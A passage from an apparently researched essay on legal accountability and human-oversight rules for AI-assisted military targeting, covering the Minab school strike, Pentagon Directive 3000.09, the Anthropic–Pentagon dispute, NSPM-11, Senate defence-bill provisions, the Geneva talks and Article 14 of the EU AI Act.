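The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. It defines the war crime of attacking civilians as intentionally directing an attack at them. The operator honestly mistook the target for a weapons store, and a mistake of fact like this rules out the required intent.

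The commander didn't know the bakery was one of the wrong targets. The statute counts people as intending a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so a prosecutor might argue that a 99.5% chance of hitting at least one wrong building meets that standard. It is unclear whether a court would accept statistical knowledge about a whole list as intent to attack the people in one building.

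Under the rule of command responsibility, military commanders can also be guilty if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. But the rule requires a crime by someone under their command, and here the operator committed none and software can't commit one. To convict the developer of assisting a crime, prosecutors would normally have to show that the developer meant to help someone commit it. The ICC tries only individuals, so it can't try the company or the state.

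Other courts may go further. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" can include doing so recklessly, which would make the commander more likely to be convicted. National law can also punish negligent killing or neglect of duty. But governments are often reluctant to prosecute their own forces. After the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, the US military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges. It said the label "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

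The state's position is different because Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and states can breach most of their duties without intending to. If the strike on the bakery broke the duty to take feasible precautions, the state would owe compensation even if everyone had acted in good faith. However, victims can seldom claim it in court, because foreign states usually have immunity for their military acts. If the staff had taken every feasible precaution, the state might have broken no rule and owe nothing.

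### Minab and the lack of a ruling

No court appears to have decided who is responsible for a strike that a person approved on an AI system's recommendation. The strike on the school at Minab could lead to the first major official finding on the question.

The most specific account of Maven's role comes from a Bloomberg investigation, described in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven included the school, which military records still labelled wrongly, among the sites it recommended for attack. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. If they are right, Maven had a more direct role than officials suggested in March, although people had failed to correct the label.

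David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle who was responsible, because the person may have seen only the wrong label and a recommendation based on it.

Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October, according to EconoTimes, which cited a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections.

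The UN fact-finding mission isn't a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Accounts of its finding also name different crimes. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes "launching an indiscriminate attack". A charge of deliberately attacking a civilian object would depend heavily on what the attackers believed the building was, while a charge of indiscriminate attack would put more weight on how they chose and checked it.

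Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. A finding that it had not would make the state responsible, even without proof that any officer knew about the school.

### Proposals for closing the legal gap

States could agree to pay for civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes without requiring victims to prove fault. Space law offers a precedent in a 1972 treaty that makes a country that launches a satellite liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris there in 1978. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has argued for a related idea, "war torts", which would hold states accountable for serious violations of the law of war even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly.

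A state that had to pay for every wrong target would have a reason to improve its review. But the law of war permits some civilian deaths, so states would first have to agree on whether to pay for those too. Relatives could also be paid without learning who was responsible and why the attack happened, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know.

In the bakery case, it would be very hard to prove what anyone knew without better records. Investigators would need a log of the operator's review, and also records of which version of the model produced the score and which test results the commander had seen.

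Militaries could also place duties on the people who design the review. A named officer would have to set the minimum review time for each target, decide what evidence reviewers see, and measure how many planted errors they catch. Singh's article in Small Wars Journal proposes three tests that could serve as a standard. The operator must be able to explain why the system recommended the target and what the system tends to get wrong, must have realistic time for a legal assessment, and must be free to reject even a high-confidence recommendation.

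The operator who approved the attack on the bakery had neither the time nor the explanation. Under this rule, the officer who designed the review would answer for that, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone foresaw the attack. This proposal seems the most promising because it places the duty on people who can predict mistakes and have time to prevent them. But if senior commanders demanded 1,000 targets a day and supplied too few reviewers, the named officer could become the next moral crumple zone. The officer would therefore also need the power to hold back targets that nobody has had time to check.

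## What laws and policies require of the human

Holding a named officer responsible for the quality of a review would be stricter than almost any rule states have adopted. The main US policy requires "appropriate" human judgment and largely lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate. Governments negotiating in Geneva have not agreed on whether to require human control as well as judgment. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties concerning human overseers, but it exempts military systems.

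### The Pentagon's judgment standard

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this standard without anyone approving each attack, as long as people used enough judgment in planning its use and switching it on. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop and never uses the phrase.

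The directive contains no test for whether someone has exercised enough judgment. A captain probably has when setting the ship's gun to automatic for ten minutes over open sea, but probably has not when leaving it on automatic beside a busy airport.

It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it has to break off or get more input from the operator. The display has to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The armed services have to certify that training prepares operators to exercise judgment. If a weapon uses AI, people must also be able to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways.

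The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of risk of hitting the wrong target while the mission still succeeds. It doesn't require the lowest possible risk, because a military could achieve that by never attacking.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall" with "will", which can sound more like a prediction than an obligation. A Pentagon official said the change only followed the department's style guide. The missing definition matters more than the change of verb, because the department can rewrite its own directive whether it says "shall" or "will".

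Official descriptions can make the policy sound stricter than it is. According to a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop, a definition that would include even a supervised gun that fires by itself.

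### Senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate judgment and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that testing is planned and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second, they need evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

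The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and the supervised defence of ships and bases. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. All of these must still meet the judgment standard and go through testing and legal review.

The senior officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The judgment standard still applies under a waiver, but the senior officials don't check that the weapon meets it.

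Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The three officials could therefore approve a weapon that attacks with a human out of the loop, if they decided that people had exercised enough judgment beforehand.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so a contract allowing "any lawful use" of an AI model could allow its use in such weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that term from its AI suppliers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

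The US military was already relying on Claude. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that US forces used it that month in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

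The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Unlike suppliers, commanders answer to elected leaders. Different suppliers could also impose different limits, and an officer might discover one in the middle of an operation.

The Pentagon's argument about who should decide is serious, but its assurance about weapons didn't resolve the dispute. If the department had no wish to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's limit would have restricted it little at the time. Existing policy didn't replace the limit, because the directive lets officials approve such weapons. Anthropic's position also had a weakness, because the directive has no category called "fully autonomous". The two sides could have disagreed about whether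 the limit covered a drone that chooses its own target while an operator watches several others.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some departments six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage. The Arms Control Association calls the government's actions unprecedented. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

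OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says the agreement referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The clause restricts the military only as far as those requirements do. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate judgment but doesn't require a person to control each attack, so the clause may rule out much less than its wording suggests.

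### Memorandum 11 and the missing directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, turned much of the Pentagon's position on suppliers into policy for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. They must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

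A government has good reason to stop a supplier from switching off a targeting system during a war. However, the supplier may discover a dangerous fault that the military doesn't know about. Under the memorandum, the supplier could report the fault and propose a repair, but it would need the government's approval before making any material change.

The memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and an annual review after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. By early December the Pentagon appeared not to have published a new version, leaving the 2023 text as the public statement of its policy. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

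The memorandum describes the update only in general terms. The update should ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that AI systems respect the chain of command. AI must also be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system might meet that definition even if no one approves its strikes, as long as a person can switch it off after a bad one. The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but sets no minimum for human judgment before an attack.

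The privacy group EPIC is also sceptical of those protections. It writes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to object to a rapid rewrite of the directive. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by restricting US bases or flights. An adversary who knew this might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by software that recommends targets, which the current directive mostly leaves out.

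Rules revised within 90 days would not necessarily be weaker. A short revision could close the gap for target lists, and an annual review could keep the directive up to date with agents that plan their own steps. CSIS proposes a similar change, which would treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. But the memorandum's instruction that agencies remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" supports Gallego's concern, because an official who wants a weapon quickly may regard a second round of testing as such a barrier.

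### What the Senate committee wants in law

A law would be harder to change than a directive. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Arms Control Association describes several requirements that would give it more content:

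- Human operators must be able to supervise the system.
- There must be a way to intervene or end its operation, and a fail-safe that allows manual control.
- The people in control must receive adequate data about what the system is doing.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It wouldn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

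The ship's gun would probably satisfy the supervision requirement, since an officer watches it and can switch it off. A drone with no radio link would be less likely to satisfy it. Its designers could include a timer that ends the search after an hour, but nobody could supervise the drone or take manual control before then. Whether the law would forbid such a drone might depend on whether a system that people can supervise only before launch still "allows for" supervision.

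The requirement for records works best for systems that use written rules, since an investigator couldn't tell from a log of a trained model's score why the score was so high. But if the log also included the radar trace and the model's version, engineers could rerun the trace and look for the fault.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the draft includes an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would effectively override the presidential memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. The amendment would set a legal minimum that no directive could go below. But the judgment standard it would write into law has never required a person to approve each attack, so the Pentagon could still field weapons that fire by themselves under supervision.

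The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly himself voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text, but the two chambers published separate versions that day, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

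Negotiators can drop or reword what a committee approved, so the June draft is an unreliable guide to the final law. Its rules will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass them and they become law. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026) was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards.

### Judgment or control in Geneva

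The same question has divided governments at the UN talks in Geneva, which are held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. At a session in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The standard would apply from a weapon's design through its use.

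The US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States makes the same three arguments whenever it speaks at the talks. It says the law of war already demands human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also argues that fixed standards of control could put a military at a disadvantage against opponents who ignore them, and that people remain accountable at every stage, from the lawyers who review a weapon to the operators who use it.

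The United States also holds that the right amount of human judgment varies with the system, the mission and the surroundings. A system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the time of an attack than a munition searching for targets in a crowded city. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would suit the munition much better than the drone defense system.

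But the proposed standard doesn't have to be so rigid. "Context-appropriate" allows for circumstances nearly as much as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" does, and many accounts of meaningful human control accept decisions made before an attack. The main differences are the word "control" and whether the rule binds states. A captain can exercise judgment in launching a weapon and have no influence over it afterwards. A duty of control would make it harder to justify sending that weapon out for a month without a radio link.

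Those who say existing law is enough are partly right, because using an unpredictable weapon in a city can already be illegal. The ICRC replies that states need to agree on how much uncertainty about a weapon's targets is acceptable. Besides its proposed bans and limits on area and duration, it has called since 2021 for effective human supervision, with people able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time.

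Accountability is a weaker substitute for control because it comes after the harm. Holding a commander legally responsible for a strike on a bakery doesn't help the people who were inside, though it may deter other commanders from carelessness.

In the Lieber Institute's essay, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani are fairly sympathetic to the American position but worry that flexible judgment can become a formality when software proposes thousands of targets. They cite the reports about Israel's Lavender system as a warning, though they acknowledge that US doctrine is different. They recommend minimum review procedures, systems that can explain their outputs better, and stricter control for high-risk functions. These additions would keep the basic American standard and give inspectors something to check.

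On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the convention's members agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Government experts have two years to draw up a text. The members left open whether it will be legally binding and didn't commit to negotiating a treaty. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Until states agree on new rules, the existing law of war applies, and it doesn't specifically require a human in the loop.

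### Nuclear weapons and other military decisions

Governments have found it easier to promise human control of nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

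The statements from 2026 are broader but less well documented. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

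| Commitment | What it covers | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the meeting |
| China's account of the Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | AI in general | A Chinese statement |
| Bessent's account of the same talks | All military decisions made with AI | Nothing in the statements released after the talks |

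None of these is a treaty, and none includes a way for one country to check what the other is doing. The written wording is also vague, since "human control" of AI could mean that an officer approves each strike or that a general can shut down a system that has been firing for an hour. If the United States accepted Bessent's version literally, it would have to explain what human involvement means for a ship's gun in automatic mode, where the last human decision may be to switch it on.

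The Senate committee's bill would put a narrower nuclear rule into US law. It would prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

The committee's rule also appears not to cover software that warns of an attack. In 1983 the Soviet warning system raised an alarm that might have led people to launch missiles, although the system didn't make launch decisions itself. A president with ten minutes to decide and only an AI system's warning to go on would comply with a ban on AI launch decisions. The 2022 policy is better because it also covers actions that inform the decision, although a person who merely passed on the alarm might satisfy its requirement.

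### Police, borders and the EU AI Act

For security systems outside the military, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifies in much more detail what a human overseer must be able to do. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many uses of AI in policing, migration and border control. Border-surveillance software that picks out people in camera feeds would normally be classed as high-risk. A program that blocks suspicious network traffic generally would not, because the Act doesn't treat components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

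The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it is malfunctioning and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure. The Act specifically requires that they can stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

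These duties address most of what the person pressing a button under orders lacked. But the Act doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation could train its staff very well and still send them more alerts than they can examine.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. At least two competent, trained and authorised people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

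A second check might help, as an invented example shows. Suppose cameras at a station scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. The software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 100 people, so only about 8% of its matches are right. If each checker rejects 80% of the wrong matches and 10% of the right ones, the first leaves about 20 wrong matches and eight right ones. A second, independent checker would leave about four wrong matches and seven right ones.

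If the second checker just agreed with the first, there would still be 20 wrong matches. The word "separately" should discourage that, but the Act's preamble suggests that an automatic record that two different people verified the match may be enough. Such a record can't show whether the second person looked carefully.

The two-person check doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A government could therefore drop the check for police and border guards, who are among the most likely to use such systems, while a private security company at a stadium would still need two people. The other requirements of Article 14 would still apply. The Act also mostly bans police from using live facial recognition in public places. Where it allows an exception, police can't make a decision that has adverse legal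 effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. AI used only to operate a ship's gun or to list targets for air strikes is therefore exempt. The Act's preamble states that the law of war is a more suitable framework for military systems and that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. If an army lends its surveillance software to the police for a football match, the exemption does not cover that use.

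The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready. Under that proposal, they would apply no later than 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification and border control, and no later than 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval.
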